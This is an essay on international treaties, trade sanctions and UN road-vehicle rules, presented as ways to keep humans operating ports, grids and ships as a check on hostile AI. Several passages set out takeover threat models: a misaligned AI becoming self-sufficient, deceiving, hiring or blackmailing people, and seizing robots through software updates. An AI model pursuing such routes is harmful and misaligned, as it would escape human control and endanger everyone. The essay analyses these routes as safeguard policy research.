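# International conventions and trade clubs as ways to limit the automation of critical infrastructure

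## Why an automation limit might need to be international

A human-operation rule is a legal requirement that a qualified person operate a given system or be able to take it over. Airliners carry pilots and cargo ships carry crews partly because of such rules. They were written with ordinary accidents in mind, but some people who worry about advanced AI want to keep or extend them for another reason. As long as people run the power plants, grids, ports and ships, an AI system that turned against people would cut off its own supplies.

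The proposal applies to critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would quickly harm a whole society, such as power, ports, transport, water and communications. Legal definitions can be narrower. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), the European Union's AI rules single out AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, a list that leaves out ports and ships.

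### An AI that still needs people

Developers train AI systems rather than writing their goals in directly, and training can leave a system acting on goals that nobody intended. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites several observed cases. The fear is that a far more capable system might pursue such a goal against human resistance. But it would still need electricity to run its chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants.

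In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote about a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry behind them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, etch chips and construct buildings. Cotra notes that whether AI reaches this point depends on what people choose to hand over as well as on what AI can do. If people kept building and maintaining the power plants themselves, AI systems capable of doing that work might still struggle to get robots into place in time.

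A human-operation rule would turn that possibility into policy. *Lessons from the Cold War*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for such a rule by analogy with nuclear deterrence, in which neither superpower could destroy the other and survive. It proposes delaying the full handover of critical infrastructure to AI, and perhaps designing data centres that cannot run without human intervention. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who doubts most stories of AI takeover, reached a similar policy in his newsletter Understanding AI. One of his readers summarised it as keeping humans in control of the physical world.

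This might work partly through deterrence, but also because operators can refuse a strange instruction and tell others about it. Lee, replying to readers, pointed out that an AI trying to build a robot army would need factories, permits and a large skilled workforce, some of whom would realize what they were making and report it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the same check on whole governments, which stay tied to human needs partly because they rely on people who can question or refuse orders. It argues that automation weakens this check gradually, with no sudden takeover.

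Automation can also make an AI harder to switch off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but dares not switch it off because it has no workable way to do the job without it. Retained human expertise and tested fallback procedures make an interruption less disruptive, so a crew that can still run the grid by hand is useful even if the AI never notices that it depends on them.

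Mohseni puts the AI's side of the dependence into a bargaining model. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could still produce without human help, so that $\theta = 0$ means total dependence and $\theta = 1$ means none. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most the share $1 - \theta$ of all resources to keep them working, because their cooperation is worth no more than that to it. Let $x_h$ be the share people need to live as well as they did before AI, and let $\gamma$ be the damage they could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output. The AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if

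$$x_h < 1 - \theta + \gamma.$$

Suppose people need a fifth of the resources and can do no damage. Once the AI can manage 85% of its output alone, it will concede at most 15%, so no deal can meet people's needs. A rule requiring human operation keeps this share, $\theta$, down by law. That makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a sufficiently strong bargainer could still push people below where they started. Mohseni concludes that leverage gives people time to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI to have the goals its makers intend) but cannot replace solving it.

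### Objections

The most obvious problem with requiring human operators is that they can be fooled. In 2025 a scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to bring about than many suppose. As The Sociable reported it, RAND's list of what an AI would need includes the ability to operate without human maintainers and the ability to persuade or deceive humans. Requiring human operators would deny an AI only the first of these two abilities.

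Lee's readers gave examples of how an AI could get help from people who wouldn't need to know what they were helping. Workers in an Amazon warehouse already follow software instructions on what to pick and pack, so a hostile system that controlled the software could use them to ship whatever it needed. An AI could also earn money from remote work and hire people in cities where it has no other presence, or break into someone's email and blackmail them.

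Inattention may do more damage than bribery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency of human overseers to trust a system too much, and adds that some decisions come too fast for a person to review. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a partial remedy in a December 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Before any consequential action, the AI would have to explain its reasons until the human understood them, using a quiz if necessary. But in Schulman's version the AI enforces this limit on itself, so the limit is least dependable when the AI has goals of its own, which is the case at issue here.

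The number of operators matters a great deal. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee discuss an AI directing unskilled workers through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain it. Lee thinks the number will stay high for a long time because the awkward jobs are scattered, and someone has to be on site for each one, such as at a particular mine in Chile.

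They also disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient, which affects how much a rule would cost. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and keep hiring people for the rest. If he is right, a requirement to keep some people on site would cost employers fairly little for decades, since they would want those people anyway. On Cotra's timeline, employers would soon have to keep people they would otherwise replace, and they would fight the rule.

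An AI might also bypass the protected systems. *Lessons from the Cold War* concedes that a rogue AI would only need to control enough to survive. Robots are the most likely route. RAND raises the possibility that a software update could put a hostile AI in control of millions of ordinary robots, though it judges that in most contexts the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks. One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots dexterous enough to replace human repair workers. Another preferred to let an on-site operator control up to ten of them, with no control from the internet. The first reader replied that inspectors can check for human-level dexterity far more easily than for a hidden wireless link. This exchange is about as close as the discussion has come to drafting a rule.

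Automation also saves lives and money. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, describes a hypothetical hospital where adopting AI raises the number of patients saved each week from one hundred to two hundred. Anyone who then proposed removing the AI would be proposing to let a hundred more patients die each week. The same would apply to a port or a railway if automation reduced accidents there. Schulman worried that each occupation would lobby for its own protection and present it as a safety measure, and he gave the example of the union that kept conductors on New York's subway trains.

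This objection is strong where failures are frequent and small, because good accident statistics can settle whether the machine does better. It is weaker for rare, very large failures, which those statistics mostly miss. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman suggested that firms run by AI might look better most of the time and still carry a higher risk of going badly wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends limited and reversible AI authority with human fallback for high-risk actions, based on how faults spread between connected systems. So part of the case for human operators holds even if no AI ever turns hostile. That part supports keeping people able to take over, though it does not obviously support keeping a person in every crane.

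### The port that keeps its crane operators

Suppose two container ports in neighbouring countries serve the same inland region. Port A's government requires a human operator for each crane, while Port B's allows automation, and B automates. If the operators add $10 to the cost of handling a container, a shipping line that moves 500,000 containers a year through A can save $5 million a year by switching to B. When some lines switch, Port A loses fees and jobs, and its government comes under pressure to drop the rule.

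The region's goods now arrive through cranes that no human operates, so the rule has failed at its only purpose. This is a bigger problem than the lost business. Economists use the term "leakage" for the movement of a regulated activity to places where the rule does not apply. Port B's government is also a free rider, a state that gains from others' restraint without restraining itself. If operators at A do make a hostile AI less likely to succeed, people in B are safer too.

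Not all infrastructure business moves abroad this easily. A town can't buy its tap water from the other side of the world, so a national rule for waterworks might hold for years. Electricity is in between, since an aluminium smelter can move to a cheaper grid but a household can't.

A national rule could fail even if it cost nothing, because an AI that could secure power, chips and repairs in one permissive country would not need the operators in the others. In Mohseni's model, when the AI can get the same input from several competing groups of people, each group ends up with only what it would have had if bargaining failed, however badly the AI needs the input. The groups regain their leverage if they act as a coalition. In the crane example, that means A and B would have to adopt the rule together.

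Patel raised the worry with Schulman that a company that keeps people in the loop would lose to one that doesn't, and that the same would be true of countries. He asked what would happen if China declined to keep people in the loop. Schulman answered that either every country would have to agree or the companies that supply the models would have to impose the requirement themselves. The MIRI essay is more pessimistic. It compares two trading firms with equally good AI, one of which checks each recommendation while the other executes them unchecked and makes far more money. It predicts that societies will willingly hand over their infrastructure well before any AI tries to seize it.

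The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a detailed plan for a joint limit. Its scenario, offered as a recommendation, not a forecast, has the United States and China act to delay superintelligence. Under the terms quoted in a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let their production of robots and computing grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the American cap stands at 80 million robots, and a permit for one more costs about $200,000. The reviewer thinks the real price would be higher and expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A permit price like that also indicates how much a country could gain by cheating.

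### How states bind one another

The usual instrument is a convention, a treaty open to many states. It binds only the states that ratify it, which means formally accepting it, often after a vote in parliament. Conventions tend to state duties in general terms, so governments often leave the detail to a technical code that a specialist body can revise as the machinery changes. A code for cranes might specify how many one operator may supervise and how quickly the operator must be able to take control.

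Some arrangements rely on embarrassment, such as peer review, in which states report on themselves and question one another, with no penalties. Others use money, such as trade clubs, which are groups of states that share a standard and impose trade costs on states outside the group. A border adjustment is a charge on imports that matches a cost domestic producers already pay. In the example, it would be $10 on each container that came through B, enough to cancel the saving. This charge would be a process-based trade measure, an import rule that depends on how a product was made (here, how it was moved) and not on what it is. Customs officers couldn't enforce it by inspection alone, because a container looks the same whether or not a person lifted it.

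A ship's flag state is the state where its owner registers it and whose law governs it. The port state is the state whose port the ship is visiting. Port state control is the port state's inspection of foreign ships, which it has the power to detain.

Past agreements of all these types can serve as evidence on whether a human-operation rule could hold across borders, if the same three things are examined in each: what it required, who checked compliance, and what violators and outsiders lost. The exact requirement matters because "human oversight" could mean a driver at the wheel or a supervisor watching forty screens in another country, and a state can honour the looser reading while automating nearly everything. Checking is easier for ships and aircraft, which travel to places where foreign officials can board them, than for a power station, which stays inside a country that may refuse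 to let inspectors in. As for losses, the government of port B has so far lost nothing and has gained the cargo.

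## When a treaty can enforce itself

No court can make Port B's government adopt the crane rule. A state may refuse to join a treaty, and it can usually leave one by giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett has spent much of his career studying which treaties, mostly environmental ones, can survive under those conditions. His early paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concluded that treaties can do little to help when many countries share a resource.

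A treaty is self-enforcing if each member prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, with no outside authority to compel them. Barrett's test for this is whether the membership is stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

### Ten states, four members

Suppose ten equal states each choose between keeping human operators in their critical infrastructure and automating it. Keeping them costs a state 3.5 units. It also gives all ten states, including the one that pays, a benefit of 1, because a hostile AI would find it a little harder to do without people. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If $k$ states keep their operators, the payoffs are

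$$\text{keep operators: } k - 3.5 \qquad\qquad \text{automate: } k.$$

A state acting alone always does better by automating, since it saves 3.5 and loses only its own contribution of 1. If every state reasons this way, all ten automate and each gets 0, whereas each would get 6.5 if all ten kept their operators.

Some of them could instead sign a treaty and decide jointly whether to keep operators. Three signatories would get −0.5 each by keeping operators, so they wouldn't do it. Four would get 0.5 each. If one of the four left, the other three would stop keeping operators and everyone would get 0, so nobody leaves. The six outsiders get 4 each without keeping operators themselves. An outsider that joined would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so nobody joins.

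Groups of more than four are unstable. If all ten states join, a member that leaves raises its payoff from 6.5 to 9 units, because the other nine still get 5.5 each from the rule and have no reason to abandon it. Members of groups of five to nine also gain by leaving, for the same reason. In a group of four, a departure would lead the remaining members to abandon the rule, so only a group of that size is stable. The ten states together then get 26 units out of a possible 65.

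This is the linear model from Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here the cost is 3.5 and the benefit is 1, so the stable number is 4. Oddly, a higher cost can increase the stable number of members.

| Cost of keeping operators | Stable group | Payoff to each if all ten joined | Share of the possible total achieved |
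|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 6.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

All ten states join only when the treaty barely helps them. When cooperation is worth a lot, the remaining members carry on after one leaves, so the state that left is not punished. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can hold nearly 200 countries together only if the total gains from cooperating are small.

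The linear model treats restraint as all or nothing, whereas Barrett's earlier model lets each country choose how much pollution to cut. In a worked example of the earlier model with ten countries, published by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the stable group has three members and captures about 12% of the gains from full cooperation.

The four members could pay a fifth state to join, but the payments themselves invite free riding. The fifth state would need at least 2.5 to make up for what it gives up, and its joining is worth 4 to the existing members together, so a deal seems possible. However, a member that pays its quarter of the bill ends up with about 0.9, while a member that leaves and lets the other four carry on gets 4. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, reports the general finding that, when threats must be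 credible, such payments by themselves have almost no effect on what a treaty can sustain.

### Does it help that states meet every year?

States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a defection later. Suppose all ten states agree that if any of them automates, all of them will automate forever. A defector then gets 9 for one year and nothing afterwards, while a state that complies gets 6.5 every year. Any state that values a payoff next year at more than about 28% of the same payoff this year will comply, so full cooperation appears easy.

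Barrett objects that nobody would carry out the threat. After a defection, all ten states could agree to ignore it and go back to 6.5 each. They know this beforehand, so the threat deters no one. He therefore allows only punishments that the punishers would still want to impose even if they could renegotiate.

The best such punishment is milder. The defector makes amends by keeping its operators for a year while the other nine states automate. Each of the nine would get 1 that year, from the defector's effort, but 6.5 if they forgave it immediately, so they forgive it. If there were only four states in the world, punishing would bring 1 and forgiving 0.5, so the threat would be believable. The limit is again four states.

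### Why real treaties are bigger

Many treaties have over a hundred members, and some of them require real effort, but the commonly used version of the model, like FAO's, predicts at most three members however large the costs and benefits are. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) surveys economists' work on this mismatch since the 1990s. The three-member limit depends on the curves chosen for costs and benefits, and other curves allow large groups.

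The basic model also assumes that when one state leaves, the others stay. A state that expects others to follow it out has less reason to leave. In the ten-state example, suppose states can leave but not return. A group of five, six or seven will still shrink to four, but a group of eight is stable, as four is. Each of the eight members gets 4.5, and a member thinking of leaving expects the remaining seven to shrink to four, which would leave it with 4 as an outsider. A group of ten isn't stable, because a state that leaves can expect the departures to stop at eight. With eight members, the ten states would together gain 52 of the possible 65 units, twice as much as with four.

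A treaty's length also affects whether it can enforce itself. States invest less shortly before a renegotiation, because they expect the others to demand more from a country that has already paid for clean technology. If a member quits and the rest sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will return, investment falls everywhere, which also hurts the country that quit. Harstad shows that this prospect can support much larger groups, provided that the remaining members really would choose the short agreement. In a treaty on human operators, the equivalent investment might be training schools and simulators, which a government won't fund if the rule may lapse in two years.

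The easiest correction to act on is to ask for less. In Harstad's version of the model, if members give one another's benefits a quarter of full weight when setting the terms, the stable group grows from three members to nine. Each of the nine contributes as much as each of the three did, so the total triples. By this logic, a rule requiring one qualified person who can take over a row of cranes might achieve more than one requiring an operator per crane, if many more governments would sign it. The looser rule would still have to be strict enough that the person really could take over.

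These corrections make large treaties possible but not certain. They mostly work by changing what a state expects to happen if it leaves, so a state that expects everyone else to keep to the treaty anyway will still be tempted to leave.

### Cutting trade with outsiders

In *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Barrett added a different kind of pressure, with members restricting trade with states outside the treaty. Suppose that in the ten-state example each member stops trading with every outsider, and each state loses 0.5 for every partner it stops trading with. An outsider facing $k$ members now gets $k - 0.5k$. If it joins, it pays 3.5 for its operators and loses 0.5 for each of the $9 - k$ states still outside.

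| States already in | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

An outsider is indifferent to joining when the treaty has seven members and strictly prefers to join once it has eight, so the ninth state joins and then the tenth. Full membership is then stable, because a state that left would drop from 6.5 to 4.5. Having no treaty is also stable, because the first state to adopt the rule and cut off the other nine would get −7.

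The difficulty is now getting enough members at the start, rather than keeping them in. A state that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will expect four or five members and stay out. Similarly, *Boon or Bane?* (2018), a study of climate treaties, finds that the threat of trade sanctions might bring everyone in only after a large enough coalition has formed.

A minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once a set number or share of states has joined, deals with this. If the number is eight, signing early is safe, because a signatory has no obligations and does not have to cut off trade with anyone until seven others have signed. Once eight have signed, the last two have reason to follow. States accept such clauses even when they would like to free ride. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental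 treaties*, model countries choosing the threshold themselves and find that they choose one that binds. A threshold is less effective without the trade penalty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, also took effect only after enough countries ratified it, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judges that this did little to change behaviour.

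Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested the idea in a laboratory game. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to contributions for the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Players tried the link more often in the first version, but also failed more often to make it work. Overall, they earned more in the second, especially when trade mattered little compared with the shared benefit. That supports negotiating the trade penalty as part of the treaty rather than having one government announce it and hope that others follow.

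### Would the members carry out the threat?

Suppose all ten states have joined and one leaves. The treaty requires the other nine to stop trading with it. Each of them gets 5 if they do and 5.5 if they keep trading. Together, the nine lose exactly as much from the ban as the state they are punishing does. The ban is worthwhile if it brings the leaver back, which would restore everyone to 6.5. But if the leaver stays out, each member has a reason to resume trade quietly and leave the others to enforce the ban.

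Harsher penalties deter more, but they also hurt the punishers more, so threats tend to become less believable as they grow. Barrett contrasts a dispute over steel tariffs with the Kyoto Protocol. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs of its own on goods such as Florida citrus, with a presidential election less than a year away. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat was credible because the Union had something to gain from carrying it out. Under Kyoto's main penalty, a country that emitted too much had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. In effect the offender had to punish itself, because it also had to agree to its own limit for that period and could insist on a generous one.

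Leakage can make the threat of a trade ban believable. Suppose each member that keeps trading with an automated outsider loses 0.6 in business to the outsider's cheaper ports. Cutting trade loses a member 0.5 but saves it 0.6, so members will do it for their own sake. Barrett thinks this is the main reason outsiders believed the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. So the cargo that Port A lost to Port B might also make A's threat believable. But if Port A's government has little business to lose, its threat to cut trade over cranes will look like a bluff.

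Countries outside the club may also retaliate. William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club assumes that they promise in advance not to, but Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that anyone would keep such a promise. When retaliation is allowed, their model is more likely to end with everyone free riding.

States aren't equal either. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulate two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and environmental damage. Depending on how unequal the groups are, a threatened embargo may hold the agreement together, or be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. A trade ban can also look unfair, because some countries might gain little from a human-operation rule, and forcing them to pay for it would mostly protect others. Barrett proposes combining the threat with compensation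 for their costs. Penalties may still fail if states facing real ones negotiate weaker obligations so that nobody ever has to use the penalties.

### Other payoffs

So far an automating state has gained only by saving the cost of its operators. It might also pull ahead of its rivals, for example through faster weapons production, in ways that a trade ban can't undo. Let it gain an extra $r$ over each rival that still keeps its operators. A state that leaves a full treaty with the trade ban in force gets

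$$9 - 4.5 + 9r = 4.5 + 9r,$$

compared with 6.5 for staying. Full membership breaks once $r$ exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. Each member gets a benefit of 1 from every other state's restraint, so a rivalry worth less than a quarter of that is enough to wreck the treaty.

Members could try to compensate with a heavier ban. To keep everyone in, the penalty per pair has to exceed $r$ by about 0.28. If $r$ is 1, the penalty must be about 1.28, and each member must be ready to lose that much while punishing a single leaver. That is more than the 1 it would gain in a year from the leaver's return. Rivalry does the most damage here because it raises both the reward for leaving and the loss members take when they punish a leaver together.

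The example also assumed that each state's restraint adds some safety, but one permissive country might be enough to supply a hostile AI. Suppose, then, that states get the benefit of 10 only if all ten keep their operators. Universal restraint still gives each state 6.5. A state that leaves now gets 0, because it can no longer benefit from the others' restraint, so no trade ban is needed to keep it in. But universal automation is stable too, since the only state to keep its operators would lose 3.5 and gain no safety.

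In this version, no state wants to defect from a treaty that all the others are keeping, so punishment hardly matters. Each state needs assurance that the others will comply. Keeping its operators is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others will keep theirs is above 35%. If the others decide independently, a state must be about 89% sure of each one. Inspections and public reporting would therefore do more good than sanctions, and a minimum participation clause would have to require all ten states.

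In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) studied a similar case, in which catastrophe follows if countries' combined efforts fall short of a known threshold. He discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues that gave six players €40 each. Over ten rounds they could pay into a common fund, and unless it reached €120, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Only five of ten groups succeeded. The players couldn't communicate, and Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved their problem. If all six sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one refuses, the other five do best by paying €84 between them, which leaves the refuser to choose between paying the last €36 and probably losing everything. Refusing would therefore leave a player with €4 instead of €20, so all six sign.

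This optimistic result depends on everyone knowing where the threshold is. When they don't, a country that makes slightly less effort only makes catastrophe slightly more likely, so each is again tempted to leave the effort to others. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe does not have this effect. An automation limit would face the first kind of uncertainty, because nobody can say how many automated ports or power stations an AI would need before it could do without people. Governments could agree that losing control would be a disaster and still fail to coordinate, because none of them could tell whether automating its own ports would cross the threshold.

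Human operators might instead mainly protect the state that keeps them. Suppose a state's operators bring it a benefit of 4 and bring each of the other nine states 2/3, so that each state again receives 10 if all ten keep their operators. Since keeping them costs 3.5, a state gains 0.5 by doing so, whatever the rest do. All ten therefore keep their operators without a treaty, and each gets 6.5 after costs. A treaty might still help with leakage, or with poorer states for which the cost is higher than 3.5, but it wouldn't have to hold back nine states that would rather automate.

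### Grids, ports and ships

Power grids come closest to this last case, at least for ordinary accidents. If a grid fails and nobody can run it by hand, the country that automated it suffers most of the damage, so its government may well keep control-room operators out of self-interest. For defence against a hostile AI, however, grids look more like the all-or-nothing case, because one automated grid could power a great many chips.

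Barrett also assumes that everyone can see who is complying, which fits grids badly. He argues that when compliance is visible, a treaty that can deter states from leaving will also deter cheating, because a cheat can do no more damage than a state that leaves. But a government could keep people in the control room while software made every decision. In the ten-state example with the trade ban, a state that automates secretly gets 9 if nobody notices and 4.5 if the others find out and stop trading with it, so it will cheat unless the chance of detection is above about 56%.

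Ports are more visible, and they compete mainly with their neighbours, so a useful agreement might need only a handful of states. Small numbers help considerably in Barrett's model, where two states can always sustain full cooperation but three may already be too many. Neighbours also deal with each other often enough to reward cooperation and retaliate for harm. Leakage between nearby ports is severe, but as shown above, it also gives them a reason to carry out a threat against any port that automates.

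Ships suit the trade penalty best. A port can turn away a single vessel without cutting off a whole country, and other ships can usually carry the cargo, so the country imposing the penalty loses little. Shipowners want access to as many ports as possible, so they have more reason to meet a standard as more ports demand it. Barrett's 2003 book uses the agreement on oil pollution from ships as an example. As Barrett and Dannenberg summarise it, coastal states wanted to keep tankers that broke the new technical standard out of their ports anyway, and the standard spread because a tanker that couldn't enter those ports was little use to its owner.

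## The road treaties that required every vehicle to have a driver

Two international conventions, the first from 1949, require every road vehicle to have a human driver. Most large car-making countries belong to at least one of them. Governments relaxed the rule once cars could drive themselves.

Under the Geneva convention of 1949, every vehicle "shall have a driver", and drivers must be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times (Smith, 2020, *New Technologies and Old Treaties*). The Vienna convention of 1968, intended to replace it, repeats both requirements in nearly the same words (Smith, 2020).

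The stated aim of the 1949 Geneva convention was to develop international road traffic and make it safer through uniform rules. The preamble to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) gives much the same aim. Members also agreed on terms for admitting one another's vehicles and drivers. In 1949 a vehicle needed a driver whether it was motorized or horse-drawn, so the clause requiring one described normal practice and imposed no new burden.

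The United Nations lists 103 parties to the Geneva convention and 91 to the Vienna convention. The main car-making states divide as follows.

| State | Geneva 1949 | Vienna 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | Yes |
| France, Italy, Sweden, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| United States, Japan, India, Canada | Yes | No |
| South Korea, Spain | Yes | Signed, never ratified |
| China | Only for Hong Kong and Macao | No |

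Mainland China, which makes more cars than any other country, therefore has no obligation under either treaty.

International enforcement was weak. The Vienna convention allows a party to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but Russia, Sweden, Türkiye and more than a dozen others declared that they would not accept this. The driver requirement had the most force in countries that had copied it into their own traffic laws.

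### Was automated driving already legal?

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that administers both conventions, has had automated driving on its agenda since about 2001. Smith describes three positions. Under the strictest, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so at least some automated cars have none. Under a looser reading, a person who chooses the destination or can tell the car to stop also counts. Other governments argued that the driver requirement does not apply to automated driving, because the conventions were not written with it in mind.

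The strict reading appealed more to countries that had joined the Vienna convention and written its terms into national law. Countries that belonged only to the Geneva convention had a practical reason to resist it, because if automated driving needed an amendment, they had almost no way of getting one. Amending the Geneva convention takes active acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which would now mean 69 governments. No amendment has ever passed, though Austria and France both tried in the 1960s. The 47 states that belonged to both conventions in 2020 risked having to argue that the same car had a driver under one treaty but not under the other.

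In 2018 the Forum adopted a resolution by consensus that recommended, among other things, that automated vehicles obey traffic rules. Governments that thought such vehicles were already lawful took the resolution as support for their view, while those that disagreed took it as a first step towards an amendment.

A narrower amendment to the Vienna convention had already taken effect in 2016. Under certain conditions, it "deemed" driver-assistance systems to satisfy the requirement that the driver be able to control the vehicle, though the car still needed a driver. Negotiators could use the same technique again, leaving the requirement in place and declaring that something new satisfied it.

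By then, Smith reports, several parties seeking a further amendment thought delay would put them at a disadvantage against other countries. They hinted that they might send a proposal to the UN Secretary-General without the Forum's backing, or withdraw from the convention and rejoin with a reservation (a statement that a state does not accept a particular clause). In Barrett's terms, the treaty was no longer self-enforcing for these members unless it was amended.

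### Article 34bis

Eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, submitted the next amendment in 2020. Under Article 34bis, a moving vehicle counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system, which does all the steering, monitoring and responding to traffic for a sustained period. The system must comply with the technical rules for vehicles that apply in the country, including any international ones, and with that country's law on how such vehicles may operate. A government can therefore require a human supervisor or let the car drive with nobody in charge.

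The wording of Article 34bis was deliberately ambiguous. Governments that thought driverless cars were unlawful could treat it as a change in the law, while those that thought they were already lawful could treat it as confirmation and keep their existing reading of the same words in the Geneva convention.

The Vienna convention also has a much easier amendment procedure. Under its text, which the Finnish Government (2021) circulated during the process, a proposal counts as accepted if fewer than a third of the parties object within twelve months. The United Nations sent out Article 34bis on 14 January 2021. The convention then had about 85 parties, so blocking the amendment would have taken nearly thirty objections. The UN record lists only four governments that wrote to accept it: Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The United Kingdom did so three days before the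 deadline. The amendment took effect in July 2022.

A government with no driverless cars and no plans for any had little reason to respond, and its silence helped the amendment pass. The silence may have reflected real agreement, since the Forum works by consensus, but the procedure treats agreement and indifference the same way. If the Vienna convention had used the Geneva convention's procedure, the same silence would have blocked the amendment.

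Article 34bis applies only in the country whose rules the system meets. Its sponsors explained in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) that no state should have to accept automated vehicles, or act to prevent them, merely because another state allows them. Without this limit, the owner of a driverless lorry that was lawful in France might have argued that Italy had to admit it as a vehicle with a driver.

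The limit made the amendment easy for cautious governments to accept, because they could still require drivers at home. But they could no longer claim that a neighbour's driverless cars broke the treaty. The convention now left each country to set its own rules for driverless vehicles, with no common minimum of human control.

### The 2026 regulations

Four years later, on 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a separate UN body, adopted the first global technical rules for fully automated driving. The rules centre on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

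A manufacturer must first state where the system is meant to work, including the types of road, speeds and weather. It then identifies what could go wrong and uses simulations, track tests and drives on real roads to support its claim that it has dealt with each hazard. Auditors examine how the company manages safety, and regulators can ask for more tests. After the cars go on sale, the company must monitor them and report safety problems, and each car must record safety data. There is no numerical pass mark; one general requirement, for example, is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

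According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an automated system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Companies can interpret this benchmark differently. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance asking each manufacturer to explain how it applies the benchmark (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Some manufacturers might compare the system with a model of a reference driver, while others might look at how it behaves.

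The World Forum also amended about 90 older regulations to cover automated vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that these include vehicles without traditional driver controls. Their inclusion matters more to a rule requiring human operation than the legal fiction in Article 34bis does, because a government can restore the duty to have a driver by changing the law, but nobody can take over a car that has no steering wheel or pedals.

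### Two votes and one reward

The World Forum put the same rules into two agreements that place different obligations on their members. Under the 1958 agreement, members recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. More than half of its 62 parties voted on the rules, and CTV News reports that all those that voted were in favour. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement.

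Parties that do not respond are again counted as accepting. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will pass unless more than a fifth of them, or at least 13 of the 62, object within six months. Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027, although any party can decline to apply it.

The United States and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour, including the European Union, Japan and Russia. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, and nobody voted against.

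A yes vote under the 1998 agreement commits a government to little. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each party should start a domestic process for adopting some or all of the rules. If it decides it cannot adopt them, it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. China told the meeting that it was willing to implement the rules. It had earlier described a national regulation that was based on the draft but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

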